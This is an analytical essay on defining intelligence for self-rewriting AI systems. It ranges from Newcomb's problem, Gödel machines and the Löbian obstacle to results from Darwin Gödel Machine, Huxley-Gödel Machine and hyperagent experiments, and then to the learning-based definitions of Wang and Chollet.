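So far, "rational" has meant maximising expected utility, but decision theorists disagree about how to calculate it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. An agent can take both a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

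Causal decision theory compares actions by what they cause. The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes cannot change what is in the closed one, and it adds $1,000 whether that box is full or empty. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both. Evidential decision theory compares actions by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent has chosen them. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because that is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

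Suppose the causal decision theorist is a program that can rewrite itself before the predictor examines its code. At that point, its code does affect what the predictor will put in the box.

| Program at the time of the prediction | Chance that the closed box is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Takes only the closed box | 99% | $990,000 |

By its own causal reasoning, the program should rewrite itself to take a single box, and it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so. The rewrite would be worthwhile even if the predictor were right only 51 per cent of the time, since the break-even point is 50.05 per cent.

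The rewritten program still differs from an evidential decision theorist. Suppose the program rewrites itself at noon. If a predictor examines it at one o'clock, the rewrite can affect the prediction, so the old program would design its successor to take one box. If a predictor examined the old code at eleven, the rewrite comes too late to affect the prediction, so the old program would design its successor to take both. An evidential decision theorist takes one box in each case. So does a follower of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017 and which treats a decision as the output of a calculation that the predictor may have carried out too. A self-rewriting system may therefore keep traces of the theory it started with, and two systems that remove every flaw they can find might still end up with different decision procedures.

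Causal decision theorists can answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. This reply has some merit, because another predictor could pay $1,000,000 only to programs that would take both boxes, and then a program that takes only one box would have reason to become a causal decision theorist. Which procedure earns most depends on which predictors a system expects to meet.

Derek Parfit discussed a human version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can see that they don't. Taking the drug is rational, although it makes the man act irrationally. For much the same reason, Omohundro allows an exception to goal protection, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. A system might change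 its utility function so that it wants revenge even when taking it would leave the system worse off, and reveal this to others to deter them from harming it.

Parfit argued that a theory of rationality may require people to acquire dispositions that are irrational by its own standard, or even to stop believing the theory. He called a theory "self-effacing" if it requires people to believe some other theory instead. He did not think this showed a theory to be false, because a theory can be true even if believing it has bad effects. Similarly, if someone offered a fortune to everyone who believed that the Earth was flat, people would have a good reason to acquire the belief but no evidence for it.

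The reply protects causal decision theory as an account of which choice is right, but a definition of intelligence that relies on "rational choice" still needs to specify what that means. When the rewritten program passes up $1,000, a causal decision theorist counts that choice as a mistake. Someone who measures winnings from before the prediction counts the whole sequence as a success worth $979,000. The system has therefore become less rational by the first standard and more rational by the second.

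### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine takes the strictest approach to deciding which rewrites to make, because it accepts none without a proof of improvement. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simplified version. Their agent has a default action that it knows to be acceptable, such as doing nothing. An untrusted part of the program, the suggester, may propose another action together with a proof, in a formal theory *T*, that

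$$EU(\text{proposed action}) \ge EU(\text{default action}).$$

The rest of the program checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. As long as everything *T* proves is true, the agent cannot do worse than the default in expectation, however bad the suggester is. An action can include installing new code, so the same check applies to rewrites.

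Now suppose the agent wants to install a successor of the same design, perhaps with a faster suggester. Its reasoning should be simple. The successor will either take its own default action, which is at least as good as the present one, or take an action that it has proved to be better than that default. Either way, installing it is safe. But the second case requires the agent to prove in *T* that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor also uses *T*, then *T* has to vouch for itself:

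$$T \vdash\ \text{“if } T \text{ proves } \varphi \text{, then } \varphi \text{”}.$$

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory *T* of this kind can prove the statement "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. If *T* could prove this statement for every φ, it would also prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. If *T* is an ordinary consistent theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent therefore cannot complete the proof. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, leads the agent to reject a successor that programmers would consider an obvious improvement.

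Simply letting the agent trust its successor leads to the opposite trouble. Suppose its only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave its code unchanged and wait. It reasons as follows:

1. If I wait, my next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway.
2. I trust my next version's proofs.
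3. In both cases, the button will get pressed.
4. So I can wait.

The next version is identical and reasons in the same way, as does every version after it, so no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing back the paradox.

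Gödel machines have a further difficulty because they stay as they are by default and can rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying the same. But the machine cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so it might approve the best possible policy by accident. Because the machine cannot exclude this possibility, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than doing nothing.

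Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One uses a sequence of theories that starts with ZFC, where each later theory adds the axiom that the previous one is reliable. An agent using the seventh theory can approve a successor that uses the sixth, which can approve one that uses the fifth. After seven rewrites, the latest successor uses ZFC itself and can't justify another rewrite this way. The first agent could start with a theory further along the sequence, but every rewrite would still leave its successor with a weaker one.

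The other solution, which Fallenstein had found earlier, uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one reliable for claims of a certain form. A lineage could then go on rewriting itself indefinitely. The claims must say that something holds at every step, and a computer must be able to check each step. "The AI has not destroyed the world by step *n*, for any *n*" has that form, but "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because no finite amount of waiting could show it to be false. The reasoning behind the paradox therefore fails. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of discounted utilities can also take the required form if the utilities and discount factors are computable. They still regard a fully satisfactory solution as an open problem.

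They admit that no real agent could reason about the physical world through formal logic alone, but they expect self-improving systems to use something like it when those systems need to be very confident about a successor's source code. Switching from proofs to probabilities does not necessarily help. One system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle this way ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

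A system could also accept rewrites that are very likely to be improvements, which would let it make many changes it could not prove safe. But if each of 100 rewrites independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 37 per cent. People who build self-rewriting programs today accept this kind of risk when they rely on testing instead of proof.

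## Does a system's present performance show what it can become?

Testing a rewritten program shows what that version can do, but may not show how good later versions will be. Capability definitions, which set a required level for each task or ability on a list, have the same limit. Since 2025, experiments with coding agents have let researchers check how closely present performance correlates with later improvement.

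### Scores for a single moment

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. They placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI. They also wrote that a definition should focus on potential, by which they meant the tasks a system can already do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and not what it might become.

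*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead scores AI systems as a percentage. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it adapts tests of human intelligence to check for it. Ten abilities count for 10 points each, so a system with 100 points is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 points. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing long-term memories.

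*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this kind of definition highly for its tests and for specifying exactly whom a system has to match, but finds that it leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Self-rewriting creates a similar gap, because testers have to decide whether, and for how long, a system may rewrite itself during the test. A coding agent that added a permanent memory to its own scaffold might gain some of the 10 points that GPT-5 missed, even though its underlying model had not changed.

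The gap matters less for a model that developers train, freeze and then release, since its test results apply for as long as people use it. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review many systems that don't work this way, including some that update their memory or weights while in use. A frozen system and one that can rewrite itself could both score 57 points today, and under the definition they would count as equally intelligent.

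### How a coding agent rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The scaffold around the model is ordinary Python code, which the agent can edit. The system keeps an archive of working versions and repeats four steps:

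1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few working children, but every version keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own earlier tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

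Testing is expensive, so each new version first attempts 10 problems and gets more only if it passes that stage. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, the strongest versions attempt 200.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One useful rewrite let the agent replace specific text in a file instead of the whole file, as the original tool did. Another made it attempt a problem several times and ask a model to choose the best solution.

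The system cannot change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for keeping versions and choosing parents. In some later systems, more of these parts can change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. The reviewer gives feedback before the full test.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a version of their system with a higher coding score will also be better at rewriting itself, because that is a coding task. One of their comparisons supports this. When they used the first version as the editor throughout, scores rose early and then levelled off, so later versions were probably better editors than the first.

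Other results show how poorly a score can reflect a system's potential. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best version produced a child that scored lower than its parent. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both children. The researchers also replaced the run's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original scaffold then scored 19.0 per cent, about the same as before, while the evolved scaffold scored 59.5 per cent. Someone who tested only the original scaffold would have concluded that the newer model brought no benefit.

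### When the lower scorer has the better lineage

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption directly. They use "metaproductivity" for a version's ability to lead to good later versions, and they found that scores often predict it poorly. Their measure uses the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, a common ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of a version *a* is

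$$\mathrm{CMP}_{\pi}(\mathcal{T}, a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\,a)} U(a')\Bigr].$$

- 𝒯 is the family tree of all versions so far.
- π is the search policy, the rule for choosing which version to rewrite or test next.
- 𝒯 with the subscript *B* is the tree when the budget runs out.
- *C* is the clade of *a* in that final tree.
- *U* is the share of tasks that a version solves.

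The expectation averages over the ways the search could go. The formula takes the maximum because developers need only one good version at the end, so a failed descendant uses budget but does not otherwise count against its ancestor. This form assumes that the search can identify the best version, but in practice the search has to pick one using its own estimates.

Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and agent B solves 40 per cent. A's prompt contains tips about common bugs, which help with the tasks but hardly help A edit itself. B keeps a log of edits that went wrong, which makes little difference to any single task but helps B write better successors. Each rewrite adds 1 point in A's lineage and 4 points in B's. If all the remaining rewrites go to one lineage, its best version scores as follows.

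| Rewrites left | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 53% | 52% |
| 4 | 54% | 56% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |

A test today ranks A first. B has the higher metaproductivity if the budget allows at least four rewrites.

A real search does not know these growth rates, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates them from tests it has already run. If *s* is the number of tests that all the versions in a clade have passed between them, and *f* the number they have failed, the estimate is

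$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{s}{s+f}.$$

This estimate averages past results, so it can be slow to reflect a lineage's improvement. In the example, if every version takes the same number of tests, B's estimate overtakes A's only after seven rewrites of each, when B's is 54 per cent and A's is 53.5 per cent. The system reduces this lag by testing promising versions more often, which brings the average closer to the scores of the best members of the clade.

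It also chooses what to rewrite partly at random. For each clade, it draws a success rate from a distribution based on the results so far, which is wider when there are fewer results. It then rewrites the version whose clade gets the highest draw. It would therefore sometimes rewrite B even while B's estimate was lower. The system also limits how many versions it creates, allowing about *N* to the power 0.6 after *N* tests, or roughly 55 after 800 tests.

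To check the predictions, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each version's descendants, leaving out the version itself. They then calculated how closely this score correlated with their own estimate and with those of two other methods, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which both rely on a version's own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as an agent that edits its full Python codebase. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

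| Estimate | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that scores account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how good the best descendant is, compared with about 60 per cent for a correlation of 0.778. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate has a smaller lead on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a larger lead on Polyglot, at 0.873 against 0.357.

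The clade estimate has an advantage, however, because it uses the results of some descendants to predict the best result among the others. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant, so the estimate does not include the result it is meant to predict. But for a new version, which has no descendants, the method can use only that version's own score. Selection may also partly explain the low correlations for scores. A version has descendants only if the search picked it as a parent, and a search that favours high scorers leaves out many of the weak versions that would have strengthened the correlation.

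The three methods then started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each could run at most 800 tests. SICA reached 50.0 per cent despite repeated errors partway through. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks, reaching 56.7 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but some of this difference comes from running rewrites and tests in parallel. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1 and SICA 25.4.

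A longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On problems from a related benchmark not used in the run, its score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. This was slightly above the 39.6 per cent scored by a leading human-designed agent using the same model. "Human-level" in the paper's title refers to this kind of comparison between agent designs, not to whether the agent programs as well as a person.

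Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions under simplified conditions: only the final version counts, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and each rewrite uses one unit of it. This supports using CMP to develop an agent in a laboratory, but a system that has to do useful work while it rewrites itself does not meet these conditions.

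### Making the improvement procedure editable

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding being both the task and the means of improvement. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, will not necessarily get better at editing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also decides what to improve by following a fixed procedure that people designed for coding. Their alternative, a hyperagent, is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the language models, the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to build on stayed fixed.

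On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, doing about as well as the original system. They also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, with 71 per cent accuracy on new papers, and to design reward functions for training a simulated robot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these two tasks did slightly worse, but the differences were not statistically significant.

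To measure the skill of improving separately from the skill of doing the task, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*. A fixed meta agent *M* gets to create up to *k* new task agents, starting from task agent *A*. If *A*\* is the one that does best on a validation set, then

$$\mathrm{imp@}k = U(A^{*}) - U(A),$$

where *U* is now the score on separate test problems. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a task they had never seen, grading solutions to mathematics problems at Olympiad level. They also moved each part of the hyperagent separately. The figures are medians over five runs.

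| Parts taken from earlier runs | Score before any rewriting | Improvement within 50 new agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.0 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.0 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.630 |

All four combinations would have scored the same on a capability test, yet some had much better prospects for improvement than others. Almost all of the difference came from the meta agent. In earlier runs, meta agents had written themselves a program that tracked scores across versions and a memory of which changes had worked and which had gone too far.

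The size of the improvement is a little misleading, because the initial agent scored 0.0 for not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning to do that. An agent that chose at random among the four possible grades would be right about a quarter of the time. But the original meta agent had the same chance to fix the format, and in the median run it made no progress in 50 attempts.

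### Predicting the result, or doing without it

If scores predict later versions poorly, a system might learn to make better predictions. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecasting program to hyperagents. Before a new version is tested, the program reads the proposed change and predicts the result on each task. The predicted score is then corrected for past errors. If the corrected score is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and may revise its draft once. For example, if the parent scored 30 per cent, the forecast is 34 per cent, and recent forecasts have been 6 points too high on average, the corrected forecast is 28 per cent and the meta agent may revise.

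Every new version still takes the tests. The system compares the results with the forecasts, and every five generations the meta agent edits the forecasting program. The edited program replaces the old one only if it better predicts changes that came after the edit.

On Polyglot, Xie and colleagues recorded the best score found so far at each generation and averaged it over 40 generations. The median of this average was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. When both methods could process the same amount of text, the advantage was 10.9 per cent. On 166 new problems, the agents that the search selected improved on the initial agent by a median of 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without. A forecasting program that had developed on paper review and robot rewards also increased accuracy in mathematical grading by 4 points compared with a fresh one.

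These forecasts cover only the next version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rewrites at rounds 4 and 56 lowered the score before later versions raised it. An accurate forecast of such a drop would trigger a revision, which might remove what made the rewrite useful later. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the method to sequences of changes whose early steps bring little immediate gain.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe ELITE, a system that rewrites itself without measuring how well it solves coding problems. ELITE looks for weaknesses in its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each into a separate copy of the same parent, discards copies that fail basic checks, and reads the rest to see which changes would work together. It then writes a new version that combines those changes. The new version replaces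 its parent if it passes further checks, such as whether its main functions run.

The researchers compared the methods on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Gödel machines used results on these tasks to guide their search. The researchers then tested all the final agents on tasks from two other benchmarks. The table shows percentage scores, averaged over three runs for each method.

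| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.15 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.66 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.90 |

The Gödel machines gained more than 25 points on the benchmark that guided their rewrites and almost nothing on the others. The rewrites seem to have suited only one set of tasks. Capability definitions face the same risk. If a self-rewriting system used a definition's tests to choose its rewrites, its score could rise much faster than the ability the tests were supposed to measure.

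The evidence is mixed. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, an agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled its Polyglot score, from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent. Ren and colleagues used a different language model and found that the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 points on Polyglot, although ELITE gained more. They ran many of their comparisons only once.

ELITE also depends heavily on its basic checks. Without them, its average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4 per cent, slightly below the initial agent's. In one run, six of the first seven copies scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent when the researchers tested them afterwards, but the seventh scored 3.3. The checks let through new versions worse than their parents, and the run included two setbacks on its way from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent.

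ELITE's success gives some support to Gudwin's view that structure matters, since the system chose useful changes by reading code. Legg and Hutter could accept this without changing their definition, because the code would be evidence about future results, and those results would still determine how intelligent the later versions were.

### Potential within a budget

In *On Potential Cognitive Abilities in the Machine Kingdom* (2013), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe distinguished a machine's actual abilities, which it has now, from its potential abilities, which it could acquire. A machine's potential depends on how likely it is to acquire an ability and how quickly it would do so. People routinely judge children by their potential. A newborn baby has far more potential than a pocket calculator, even though the calculator can add and the baby cannot.

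An obvious objection to applying this idea to computers is that a universal computer can run any program, so an empty laptop could become any AI system that fits in its memory. If potential means what a machine could become, all universal computers have the same potential, apart from limits on memory and speed, and the measure is useless for comparing them. The literature on self-improvement sometimes encourages this reading. Zhang and colleagues note that Python can express any computation, which gives the Darwin Gödel Machine the potential to build any computable machine. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* likewise describes systems that can in principle modify themselves with no essential limits except those of computability.

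Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's definition avoids the problem because it depends on how likely a machine is to acquire an ability and how quickly. Suppose the laptop contains only a program that writes random strings of 100 bits, enough for only about a dozen characters of text, and runs them. If exactly one such string is the program someone wants, finding it would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average, or about 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second. The laptop could become the wanted program, but it almost certainly won't within any realistic time.

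Potential therefore has to be relative to a starting program *p*, a budget *b* and a set of surroundings *e*, which include any data, tools and help that the program receives. One way to write it is

$$\mathrm{Potential}(p, b, e) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(p_b)\,\bigr],$$

where *p* with the subscript *b* is the version in use after the system has spent its budget. The two recent measures already have this form. CMP depends on the existing tree, the search policy and the remaining budget. Imp@*k* depends on the starting agents, the method for creating new ones, the task and the number of attempts.

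The grading experiment shows that the starting program matters even among systems that could all, in principle, write any program. The systems used the same programming language and started from the same score of 0.0, but their improvement within 50 attempts ranged from nothing to 0.630. Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, with 200 rounds and meta agents that could keep rewriting themselves. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the two experiments used different procedures, comparing them does not isolate the effect of allowing more attempts, but the results fit the idea that a good starting program matters most when a system has few attempts.

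The surroundings matter because they determine how much of an improvement can be attributed to the system. When people gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold a newer model, most of its gain over the first version came from its own earlier rewrites. An estimate of the scaffold's potential would have been too low if it assumed the scaffold would keep the old model, but an estimate that assumed regular upgrades would have included the work of the company that trains the models.

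There is also no neutral budget. In the two-agent example, A has more potential if three rewrites remain, and B has more if four remain. The choice of reference machine in the universal intelligence measure can also reverse a ranking, but the budget is easier to settle in practice because the people running a search usually know how much time and money they have.

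## Would a definition based on learning do better?

Definitions based on learning judge intelligence by how a system improves rather than by the level it has already reached, so they treat something close to a system's potential as intelligence itself. This makes them natural candidates for defining intelligence in systems that rewrite themselves. Pei Wang has defended one such definition since 1995, and François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes another.

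### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to carry that procedure out. An intelligent system normally lacks one or the other. Its speed and memory are finite. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. It is also open, so it must handle whatever people tell it or ask of it, even if this contradicts its beliefs or goes beyond its skills.

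Wang reached this definition by asking how a mind differs from an ordinary program. A sorting program follows a procedure that its author knows to be correct. People often have no such procedure, or no time to use it, and still manage reasonably well. Wang therefore regards an unchanging ability as the opposite of intelligence, however many problems it solves. In *Intelligence under restriction*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he applies this view to a common complaint among AI researchers, that people stop calling a problem AI once a program can solve it. He thinks people are right to do so, because finding the solution took intelligence, but a program that already contains it only has to compute.

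"Adaptation" in this definition refers to the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a coding agent deletes a slow check from its own code because the check found nothing in 1,000 tasks, and the next task contains an error that the check would have caught. The deletion made the agent worse, but Wang would still call it adaptive because he judges a change by the system's past experience. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, judge a system only by its results.

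Wang also disagrees with their view that a definition should leave out resource limits. He says that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. In *Intelligence under restriction*, he denies that a limited system must come to resemble an unlimited one as it gets more resources, so AIXI may not be a useful ideal to approximate.

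Legg and Hutter's example of a rat with human abilities and a smaller brain is a weak objection to Wang's definition. Wang makes scarcity a condition for intelligence but does not divide a system's achievements by its resources, so the rat would not automatically rank above a human. Scarcity also explains why a system would rewrite itself, since only an agent that is short of time or knowledge has much to gain from an upgrade.

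### Is a change of core design learning or evolution?

Wang counts only adaptation within the lifetime of a single system, and only changes that depend on its past experience. In evolution, changes arise independently of experience, and later experience determines which of them survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two. Its agents base their changes on logs of earlier tests, which is learning in Wang's sense, but it also favors high-scoring agents as parents, which is closer to evolution. An agent that edited its code at random and kept the best version would only be evolving.

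Wang addressed changes of core design more directly in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), written with Liu and Dougherty. They distinguish a system's object level, which holds its beliefs and skills, from its meta level, which holds the procedures it uses to acquire them. In NARS, the reasoning system Wang's group is developing, the object level comes mostly from experience and the meta level is mostly built in. They accept that an AI could learn at the meta level too. In nature, however, meta-level change happens slowly, across a species, and a bad change is usually fatal to the individual. They would call that process "evolution" and keep the word "intelligence" for what an individual learns at the object level.

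The comparison with a species is weaker for software, because a program can try a change on a copy and go back to the old version if the copy fails. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* also says that trying various designs and keeping the best is usually unrealistic because of the time, storage and risk involved. The Darwin Gödel Machine has since done this, at least for its scaffold.

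Wang and his co-authors also warn against equating recursive self-improvement with a program's editing of its own source code. Lisp and Prolog programs have long been able to edit themselves, and a program in another language can get the same effect by changing its data. This point agrees with the earlier argument about the interpreter, whose own code never changes, and suggests that a definition should depend on whether a change affects how the system learns, wherever the system stores that change.

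They propose a measure that fits this idea. Let *S*(*t*) be a system's total problem-solving score at time *t*. Its intelligence is then

$$S'(t) = \frac{dS}{dt},$$

the rate at which the score is rising. A conventional program has a rate of zero. Most machine-learning algorithms approach a limit, so their rate falls towards zero, while NARS is meant to keep improving at a steady rate. The authors do not believe anyone can build a system whose score and rate both grow exponentially.

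Of the two coding agents in the earlier example, the one with the lower score but the faster-improving lineage is more intelligent by this measure from the start, provided the rewrites take equally long. The measure also gives "improving intelligence" a fairly clear meaning, which is a rise in *S*′. But the measure depends on how the score is constructed. Going from 90 to 95 per cent on a benchmark may be harder than going from 40 to 50, yet it counts for half as much.

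Another odd consequence of defining intelligence as a rate of learning is that a system loses its intelligence once it has learned everything it needs. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, raise a similar objection to Wang's definition. They describe "Resilient Experts", systems with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they rarely lack knowledge or resources. A bee can navigate by landmarks, by the sun, by polarised light when the sky is overcast, and by tracking its own speed and direction. It rarely lacks a way to navigate, but its navigation still seems intelligent. Their opposite case is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothes. They add that most modern people are fragile geniuses, since few could feed or shelter themselves without the technology and knowledge around them.

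Crosby and Shevlin would keep insufficiency as the unifying theme but give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it performs them. Wang's paper partly answers their objection about experts by applying insufficiency to the system's overall situation rather than to each task. Crosby and Shevlin respond by imagining an expert that is well supplied in every domain. A self-rewriting system might become such an expert by adding a routine for each problem it solves until no problem is new. It seems unlikely to remain one as long as new tasks can keep arriving. The objection is stronger in a closed setting, such as when a system rewrites itself for one fixed benchmark.

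### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet starts from the fact that designers can raise a program's score on a known task by building in more knowledge or supplying more practice, without necessarily making it better at tasks it has not met. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. When an engineer writes a program to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle, Chollet places the intelligence in the engineer's mind and treats the program as only a record of the result.

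He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and makes it relative to the following:

- The scope is the range of tasks. Chollet thinks no scope is universal and proposes tasks that matter to humans.
- Priors are what the system has before it starts on the tasks.
- Experience is the practice and data it then receives.
- Generalization difficulty reflects how far a task requires the system to go beyond what it has practised.

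Chollet proposes that if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He offers this as a useful definition for research, not the only true one. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency in learning, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

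Chollet's formal model separates the learner from what it produces. The learner has a state, a function that generates a "skill program" for a task, and a function that updates the state after feedback. During training, the learner repeatedly generates a skill program, gets feedback on how the program performed, and updates its own state. The last skill program is then tested on its own. It can use working memory, but the learner can no longer change it.

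The model can accommodate a good deal of self-rewriting. A learner's state could include the code of its own learning procedure, which the two functions would interpret. Rewriting that code would then be an ordinary update. Because the skill program is frozen during the test, a system may rewrite itself only during training, and its score reflects how well it used that opportunity.

### Prior knowledge or experience?

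The difficulty comes when a system writes what it has learned into its code. Suppose a system starts with no knowledge of a family of puzzle games and practises for 90 hours, raising its score on new puzzles from 0 to 60. It then writes its lessons into its code, and the rewritten version practises for another 10 hours and reaches 80. For simplicity, we can leave out generalization difficulty and define efficiency as the final score divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, both measured in hours.

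| Where scoring starts, and how prior knowledge counts | Prior knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten version, lessons counted at the time they took to learn | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten version, lessons counted at the 10 hours a new system would need to study them | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Rewritten version, lessons not counted | 0 | 10 | 8 |

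The system, its lessons and its final score are the same in every row. The rewritten version starts with the knowledge that the first version gained through experience, and its measured efficiency varies tenfold depending on how much testers count that prior knowledge against it. Counting the amount of experience originally needed to gain the knowledge gives consistent scores, but it requires a record of the system's history.

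Chollet has a rule that might settle which row to use. He says tests should control for knowledge priors, such as built-in facts about objects or numbers, but not for meta-learning priors, which govern how a system learns, because he thinks those "*are* intelligence". By this rule, testers should control for the lessons if they were opening moves for particular puzzles, but the last row would be right if they were a better method of forming and checking hypotheses. Chollet concedes in a footnote, however, that the boundary between the two kinds of prior is subjective, since knowledge also helps with learning. The brain's mechanism for navigating in two dimensions could count as either kind, and so could the memory that some hyperagents built, which recorded which of their changes had worked.

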